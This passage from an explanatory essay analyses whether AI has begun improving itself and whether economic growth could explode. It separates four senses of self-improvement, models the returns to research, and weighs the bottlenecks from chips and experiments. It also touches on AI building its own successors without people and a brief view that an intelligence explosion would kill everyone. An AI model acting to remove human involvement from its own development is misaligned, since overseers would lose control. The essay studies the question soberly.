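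A belief that AGI is far off is not the only reason the economists expect ordinary growth. The institute's other large survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), asks computer scientists, economists and people in AI companies and policy new questions each month over three years. The panel's median date for AGI, on the institute's strict definition, is 2050. Someone who held that date could forecast 2.5 percent growth until 2050 and explosive growth in 2051. But the economists' forecasts change little in the rapid scenario, which removes that delay.

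Small differences in annual growth become very large ones if they last. This is how big an economy would be after twenty years at a constant rate, compared with today:

| Annual growth | Whose figure | Size after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | Median economist, own expectations | 1.6 times |
| 3.5% | Median economist, rapid scenario | 2.0 times |
| 5.3% | Median AI expert, rapid scenario | 2.8 times |
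| 20% | Besiroglu's threshold | 38 times |
| 30% | Potlogea and Ho's threshold | 190 times |

### Who is on which side?

Expecting explosive economic growth and expecting an intelligence explosion don't always go together. Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, who founded a company that aims to automate all work, said in a 2025 episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, *AGI is still 30 years away*, that they find an intelligence explosion implausible and expect AGI after 2045. They are still convinced that growth will explode, and the episode's subtitle describes an economy that doubles every year. Yudkowsky expects an intelligence explosion, but almost no extra growth before it kills everyone. His growth forecast up to that point would look much like an economist's, so a poll about output alone would group the two together even though they disagree about nearly everything that matters.

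AI Frontiers suggests some earlier signs to watch. If copywriters' wages fall while those of nurses and electricians hold up, AI is managing only the tasks that Acemoglu calls easy, where anyone can check the result. If wages in very different jobs converge faster than retraining could explain, AI is starting to manage the hard tasks too. This test is weaker than it looks, because someone who expects AI to master easy tasks first and hard ones later also expects copywriters' wages to fall before nurses' do. In May 2026 AI Frontiers judged the sceptics to be ahead so far, but added that believers in explosive growth had made no claim about 2026.

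Scientific research should give a clearer answer. So far the number of discoveries has depended on the number of scientists. If discoveries began to increase with computing power while the number of scientists stayed the same, the loop that Besiroglu describes would have started, and an economist who expects 3.5 percent would have to explain why the loop will stop.

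## Has AI begun to improve itself, and do those who disagree mean the same thing?

AI research is probably the first science in which progress could come to depend on chips instead of people. Researchers do nearly all of it on computers, and they can often tell quickly whether a change worked. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Geoffrey Hinton, who helped invent the methods behind today's AI, both said AI was now building better AI. A month earlier, Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported similar claims from several industry leaders.

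Others seemed to contradict them, including some at Amodei's company. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the technical report published with the model, Anthropic found no sustained doubling of its pace due to AI. The writer Ramez Naam thought the feedback from AI to AI research was too weak to sustain an acceleration. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) reached the same conclusion with a mathematical model in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

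Hinton appears to be on both sides. In the same month, he and 21 co-authors, including Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, published *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026). The paper states, citing Cunningham's group, that the gains from automating research have "not yet reached the threshold needed to trigger an intelligence explosion". Hinton can consistently hold both views, because AI can help to build better AI without speeding up research enough to set off an explosion.

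### What counts as self-improvement?

METR (2026) blames rival definitions for much of the confusion. Everyone agrees that recursive self-improvement involves AI's capabilities feeding back into AI development. Some, including the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, use the term for any such feedback. Another researcher, Nathan Lambert, reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Clark and his colleague Marina Favaro reserve it for AI that improves itself without people.

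Karpathy and Lambert may agree about the facts. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) lists both among the people who say that AI can contribute to leading research on its own but makes only the easy advances. That is enough for self-improvement to have begun under Karpathy's definition, but not under Lambert's. If this were their only reason for disagreeing about whether it has begun, their dispute would be about the definition.

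The broad definition also covers much more than AI. Chan and colleagues point out that better computer chips run better tools for designing chips. Toby Ord nevertheless uses the term "very inclusively" in the Forethought paper on intelligence explosions, even for cases where people still do almost all the work.

At the strict end, *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) requires each AI system in a sequence to help produce a successor that can make a comparable improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources. Progress can speed up without meeting this requirement. Suppose each improvement takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, but the AI workforce doubles each time. Each improvement then takes three-quarters as long as the last. Lambert could call this self-improvement, but it doesn't meet the requirement in *From Grind to Grasp*.

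Anthropic's public statements also need careful reading. *Recursive R&D Atlas*, a website that collects evidence on automated research, quotes the company as saying in spring 2026, "We are not there yet, and recursive self-improvement is not inevitable." Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses "full" recursive self-improvement to mean AI that can build its own successors entirely. Amodei's later remark doesn't show that AI had reached that point by September.

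### Four claims in one phrase

Chalmers's subscripts can keep the meanings apart. People who say that AI is improving itself might be making any of these claims:

- **Self-improvement₁:** AI writes most of the code at the companies that develop it.
- **Self-improvement₂:** AI leads a substantial share of research tasks, and people supervise only at a high level.
- **Self-improvement₃:** AI has at least doubled the rate of AI progress.
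- **Self-improvement₄:** The feedback is strong enough for progress to keep accelerating even if the number of human researchers and chips stays the same.

| Claim | Who affirms or denies it | Measurement | Whose figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ₁ | Anthropic and Chan and colleagues affirm it | AI wrote over 80% of Anthropic's approved code in May 2026 | Anthropic's |
| ₂ | Anthropic affirms it for about a quarter of its research | 26% of research work in August 2026, up from 1% in March | Anthropic's |
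| ₃ | Anthropic denies a sustained doubling | The company's assessment of its own pace | Anthropic's |
| ₄ | Cunningham and colleagues and Naam deny it; Chan and colleagues say "not yet" | AI raises research productivity by about 9% per point of ability; the model requires 15% | Cunningham and colleagues', based partly on a survey of Anthropic's engineers |

If Amodei meant self-improvement₁ or self-improvement₂, his company's system card doesn't contradict him, because it addresses self-improvement₃. Naam and Cunningham's group don't contradict him either, because they deny self-improvement₄. The weaker claims don't imply the stronger ones, so there may be no disagreement about what AI is doing now.

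### Writing code and leading research

AI writing a large share of a laboratory's code is weak evidence of faster progress. Suppose a team used to write 100,000 lines a month, and now AI writes 80,000 and the team writes 20,000. AI writes 80 percent of the code, but the laboratory produces no more of it than before. Anthropic also reports that the number of lines each engineer added to its shared code per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. But AI can easily write more lines than a problem needs, so this doesn't mean eight times as much useful work.

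The 26 percent figure is more relevant because it covers research work that AI completed with only high-level supervision, but it still depends on a judgement about which tasks AI led. Anthropic says in its September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development that it used its own models to make the ratings. An outside group could check them by rating a random sample of the same tasks.

Other evidence suggests that AI can make some research decisions well. When Anthropic compared its models with human researchers at choosing what to do next, Claude Mythos Preview did better 64 percent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 percent for Claude models released in 2025. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary of Chan and colleagues' paper, cites OpenAI's report that its systems routinely complete research tasks that would take its staff days.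 But Chan and colleagues add that OpenAI's GPT-6 failed some debugging problems that experienced researchers could solve in hours or days.

Outside the AI companies, METR has tested AI on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People had made training 33 times faster through 82 improvements. According to The Decoder, METR estimated that each 1 percent gain took about 16 hours of human work and cost roughly $2,500. A 33-fold gain is about 350 such steps, or nearly three years of full-time work. METR then gave six AI models the highly optimised program and a budget of up to $10,000, enough to pay people for about a 4 percent gain, but the models made only small contributions.

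Cunningham and Shetty's apple-picking model could explain why AI can do well on many research tasks and badly on this one. In the model, a robot that can reach only the lower branches picks quickly at first, then can pick no more until someone builds a taller one. So AI might greatly improve a neglected program but hardly improve one that experts had worked on for years.

### Why four times the productivity isn't four times the progress

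In the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic's engineers estimated that using Claude made them about four times as productive. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Both figures come from people's own impressions, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

Even if the engineers were four times as productive, AI progress would probably not be four times as fast, because research also needs chips for experiments. Epoch AI has estimated that about a third of the cost of training models goes on researchers' salaries. If labour therefore has an exponent of one third in the usual economic formula, making it four times as productive multiplies total research effort by 4^(1/3), or about 1.6. Doubling research effort would require an eightfold gain in productivity. So the engineers could be right about their productivity, and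 Anthropic could still be right that AI hasn't doubled the pace of progress.

That 1.6 is close to what AI 2027 predicted. Lifland told Filan that in the scenario, AI makes software progress 1.5 times as fast by early 2026. But the same calculation would give only 1.1 to 1.3 with METR's survey, so the match depends on trusting Anthropic's engineers.

### When does progress feed on itself?

Progress could double in speed once and then stop accelerating. Whether it keeps accelerating depends on how much each improvement helps with the next one, compared with how much harder the next one is.

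Let A be the level of AI software, measured by how little computation it needs. If A doubles, the same ability needs half as much. Let R be research effort, and suppose that A grows at the rate

k·R^λ·A^(−β)

Here k sets the overall speed. The exponent λ measures the benefit of extra research effort, and is usually below 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly the easy improvements run out.

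If AI does all the research, doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. R therefore rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). The growth rate rises over time only if λ is greater than β, that is, if λ/β is greater than 1. Chan and colleagues call this ratio r, the returns to research effort.

Suppose λ is 1 and the first doubling of A takes twelve months. Each later doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

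| Doubling of A | β = 0.5, so r = 2 | β = 1.5, so r = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 8.5 months | 17 months |
| Third | 6 months | 24 months |
| Fourth | 4.2 months | 34 months |
| Fifth | 3 months | 48 months |
| Total for a 32-fold improvement | Less than 3 years | More than 11 years |

In both cases, AI does all the research and each system designs a better one. I. J. Good thought an intelligence explosion would then "unquestionably" follow, but in the second case progress slows down.

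The model also shows why self-improvement₃ and self-improvement₄ are separate claims. If AI made research twice as fast once and then stopped getting better at it, self-improvement₃ would be true and self-improvement₄ false. If β were 0.95, r would be just above 1, and self-improvement₄ would be true. But progress would take nearly fifteen years to double in speed, so self-improvement₃ could stay false for a long time.

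### How large are the returns now?

Ho and Whitfill, whose work Chan and colleagues cite, estimated r from past progress in three areas of AI research and got central values between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed in that range after AI took over all the research, and there were no other bottlenecks, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. Chan and colleagues stress that the estimates are uncertain and based on little data.

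AI doesn't do all the research yet, so R rises more slowly than A. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this with a condition that has three parts:

r × (gain in research effort per point of ability) × (points of ability gained as software improves) > 1

They measure ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. They estimate the last part at 6.5 and take r to be 1, because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The condition then holds if one more point of ability raises research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 percent.

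To estimate the actual gain, they compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. They assume that AI gave engineers no clear advantage then, and use the fourfold figure for the advantage today. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded, which is well below 15 percent.

But r = 1 is only one possible value. Cunningham and colleagues list several published estimates of how fast software efficiency improves. If research inputs triple each year, each of those estimates implies a different r and a different threshold:

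| Yearly improvement in software efficiency | r | Research gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3 times | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

On the last estimate, a gain of 9 percent per point would already be enough for self-improvement₄. However, the 9 percent figure equates the engineers' productivity with total research effort. If labour contributes only a third of that effort, the gain falls to about 3 percent per point, which is too low in every row. So "not yet" is the best-supported answer, but precise estimates of the distance to the threshold don't deserve much trust.

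A recent rise can also be hard to see in an average over sixteen points. If AI had made engineers 1.4 times as productive after the first eight points and four times after all sixteen, the last eight would have added about 14 percent each. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain is increasing and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Chan and colleagues go slightly further, saying that newer systems are probably approaching the threshold, but the two groups disagree much less than a headline about an "intelligence explosion" would suggest.

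### What if there aren't enough chips?

According to Chan and colleagues, if research were fully automated, a single leading company's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. These companies now employ thousands. But the automated researchers would also need chips to test their ideas.

Suppose research effort depends equally on AI researchers and experiments, so that R is the square root of their product, and the supply of chips for experiments stays fixed. Doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers but raises R by only 41 percent. In the earlier case with r = 2, doublings then stop getting faster, and each takes twelve months. If nothing can replace experiments, R stops rising once experiments become the limit, and each doubling takes 1.4 times as long as the last, as it did when r was 0.67.

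Laboratories already use most of their chips for experiments. Epoch AI estimated that final training runs took only 10 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. But we can't tell from this how much progress would slow with fewer experiments, because researchers may simply test more ideas when chips are cheap.

The main question is whether experiments must grow along with the models, since an idea that works on a small model may fail on a large one. If experiments need proportionally more computation as leading models grow, the limited data suggest that software alone can't produce an intelligence explosion. But researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and better research might improve those predictions. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how well labour can replace experiments, but their results were inconclusive.

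Some software improvements may also help only large models. Gundlach and colleagues found that training efficiency improved 2.5-fold a year for leading models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a formula in which ability equals min(A, T) × T, where T is the computation used for training. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles ability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing. They also suggest a less discouraging explanation for the finding, that researchers looked for methods that suit large models because they expected to have more chips every year.

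In practice, the number of chips grows because better AI earns more money, which pays for more chips. This can create another ambiguity, because self-improvement₄ holds the supply of chips fixed. Suppose progress accelerates only because AI companies keep buying chips with their rising revenue. One person might say that AI's success is driving its own acceleration, and another that the chips are driving it. They could agree about every purchase and result. For many purposes the choice of description wouldn't matter, but it would to a government that wanted to slow AI down by restricting chip sales.

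### Other ways the loop could stall

AI may improve some parts of its own development much faster than others. If it nearly eliminates the computation needed for a step that uses half of the total, efficiency doubles and then stops rising, much as automating half the steps in research only doubles its speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts". During a spurt, the condition for self-sustaining acceleration might hold for a while and then fail.

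AI might also get rapidly better at AI research without improving much at anything else. Programs are easy to test, but it can take years to learn whether a medical treatment or a business strategy worked. A laboratory could then have self-improvement₄ without the wider takeoff people usually imagine. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, though it might produce new ways of learning that help in other fields.

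Time is also a limit, because training runs for leading models can take three months or more. Chan and colleagues suggest that laboratories could avoid some of this delay by repeatedly improving an existing model.

Ord argues that progress can't become infinite if each round of improvement takes some minimum time. Whether this rules out an "intelligence explosion" depends on the definition. Cunningham and colleagues define one as AI's abilities becoming infinite in a finite time, while Chan and colleagues define it as AI compressing years of progress into months or less. If each round takes at least a week, AI could still do ten years' work in a week, so there might be an explosion by the second definition but not by the first.

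### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

Cotra's milestones are more precise than the phrase "AI does AI research". In Planned Obsolescence, she asks how much progress would slow if all the people disappeared from the work, and how much if all the AI did.

AI reaches *adequacy* when it can make progress without people, even if slowly. It reaches *parity* when losing the AI would slow progress more than losing the people would. It reaches *supremacy* when removing the people would speed up progress. AI has already reached supremacy in chess, if the goal is to win as many games as possible per dollar.

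Suppose a laboratory makes 100 units of progress a year with both people and AI. These invented figures show how the milestones could differ:

| Stage | Progress without people | Progress without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 0 | 50 |
| Adequacy | 5 | 40 |
| Parity | 35 | 30 |
| Supremacy | 105 | 5 |

In the first row, AI has doubled the rate of progress, so self-improvement₃ is true, but the laboratory would stop without people. Farming is still in this position. Cotra thinks yields would probably fall by well over 90 percent without modern machines, but the machines can't farm alone. The share of tasks that AI leads doesn't establish adequacy either, because AI might lead 95 percent of the research while only a person could do one essential part of the rest.

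Cotra had earlier defined "full automation" as the point where firing a leading company's whole technical staff would slow its progress by less than 25 percent. This point comes after parity. Peter's test is stricter because it requires a laboratory to improve just as quickly after sending its researchers home. AI that passed it would be close to supremacy.

She doesn't think AI has reached adequacy in AI research, because she expects that a laboratory run only by today's AI would get stuck within weeks. But she wouldn't be very surprised if it had. She expects adequacy within a couple of years, parity perhaps two years later, and supremacy within another year. She expects the last step to be quick because she thinks millions of AI researchers would massively speed up progress. Whether they would depends on the same question about experiments and chips.

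Clark has given a 60 percent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without people. In a METR study in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8 percent. These forecasts can't be compared directly, because an AI that built its successor very slowly would satisfy Clark's description and reach adequacy but might not speed up the company's progress.

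Adequacy is also hard to observe, because no company would hand its research to AI that could barely do it. A company could give an AI-only team a small project with its own chips, and have people work on an identical one. Success wouldn't prove that AI could run the whole laboratory, but if the AI team got stuck after two weeks, that would be good evidence that it couldn't.

### What should the laboratories measure?

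Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at leading laboratories. The staff can see how their companies use AI, but they also have motives to believe that their work will change the world. Either could explain the difference, and publishing more of the companies' data would help to show which explains it better.

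One important figure is the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers. In July 2026 OpenAI said that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have started at 1 percent or less, but it could have risen from 0.01 to 1 percent or from 0.5 to 50 percent. Willison (2026) describes a chart from OpenAI in which the median researcher's daily spending on AI rises from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. At the August rate, that would be $150,000 per researcher over 250 working days.

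In Cunningham and colleagues' model, how much a gain in AI ability raises total research effort depends on this share. Estimates from 2023 imply that one more point of ability has about the same effect as running 15 to 30 percent more AI researchers. For one point to raise total research effort by 15 percent, running AI would have to account for between half and all of research spending. If the share stayed near 5 percent for several years, self-improvement₄ would be hard to defend on this model.

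Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring reports of such spending, of how much AI contributes to research, and of how quickly software improves. These measurements would help to separate the views:

| Measurement | Evidence that the loop is close to sustaining itself | Evidence that it is far away |
|---|---|---|
| Give randomly chosen research teams a newer model, one point more capable than the old one | They get at least 15% more research done | They get a few percent more done |
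| Give some teams more AI researchers but no more chips for experiments | Progress rises almost in proportion | Progress hardly rises |
| Track AI's cost for each 1% gain on an already optimised training program | It falls below the human cost and keeps falling as the gains get harder | AI makes a few easy gains and then stops |
| Compare software progress when a laboratory's staff and chips stop growing | Progress keeps getting faster | Progress slows |

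The first two experiments would be expensive because a company would have to withhold its best tools or chips from some of its researchers. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper alternative to the second, in which a company could ask its research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, and both. If most said that twice the researchers would achieve little without more chips, the company should doubt that millions of AI researchers would lead to explosive progress.
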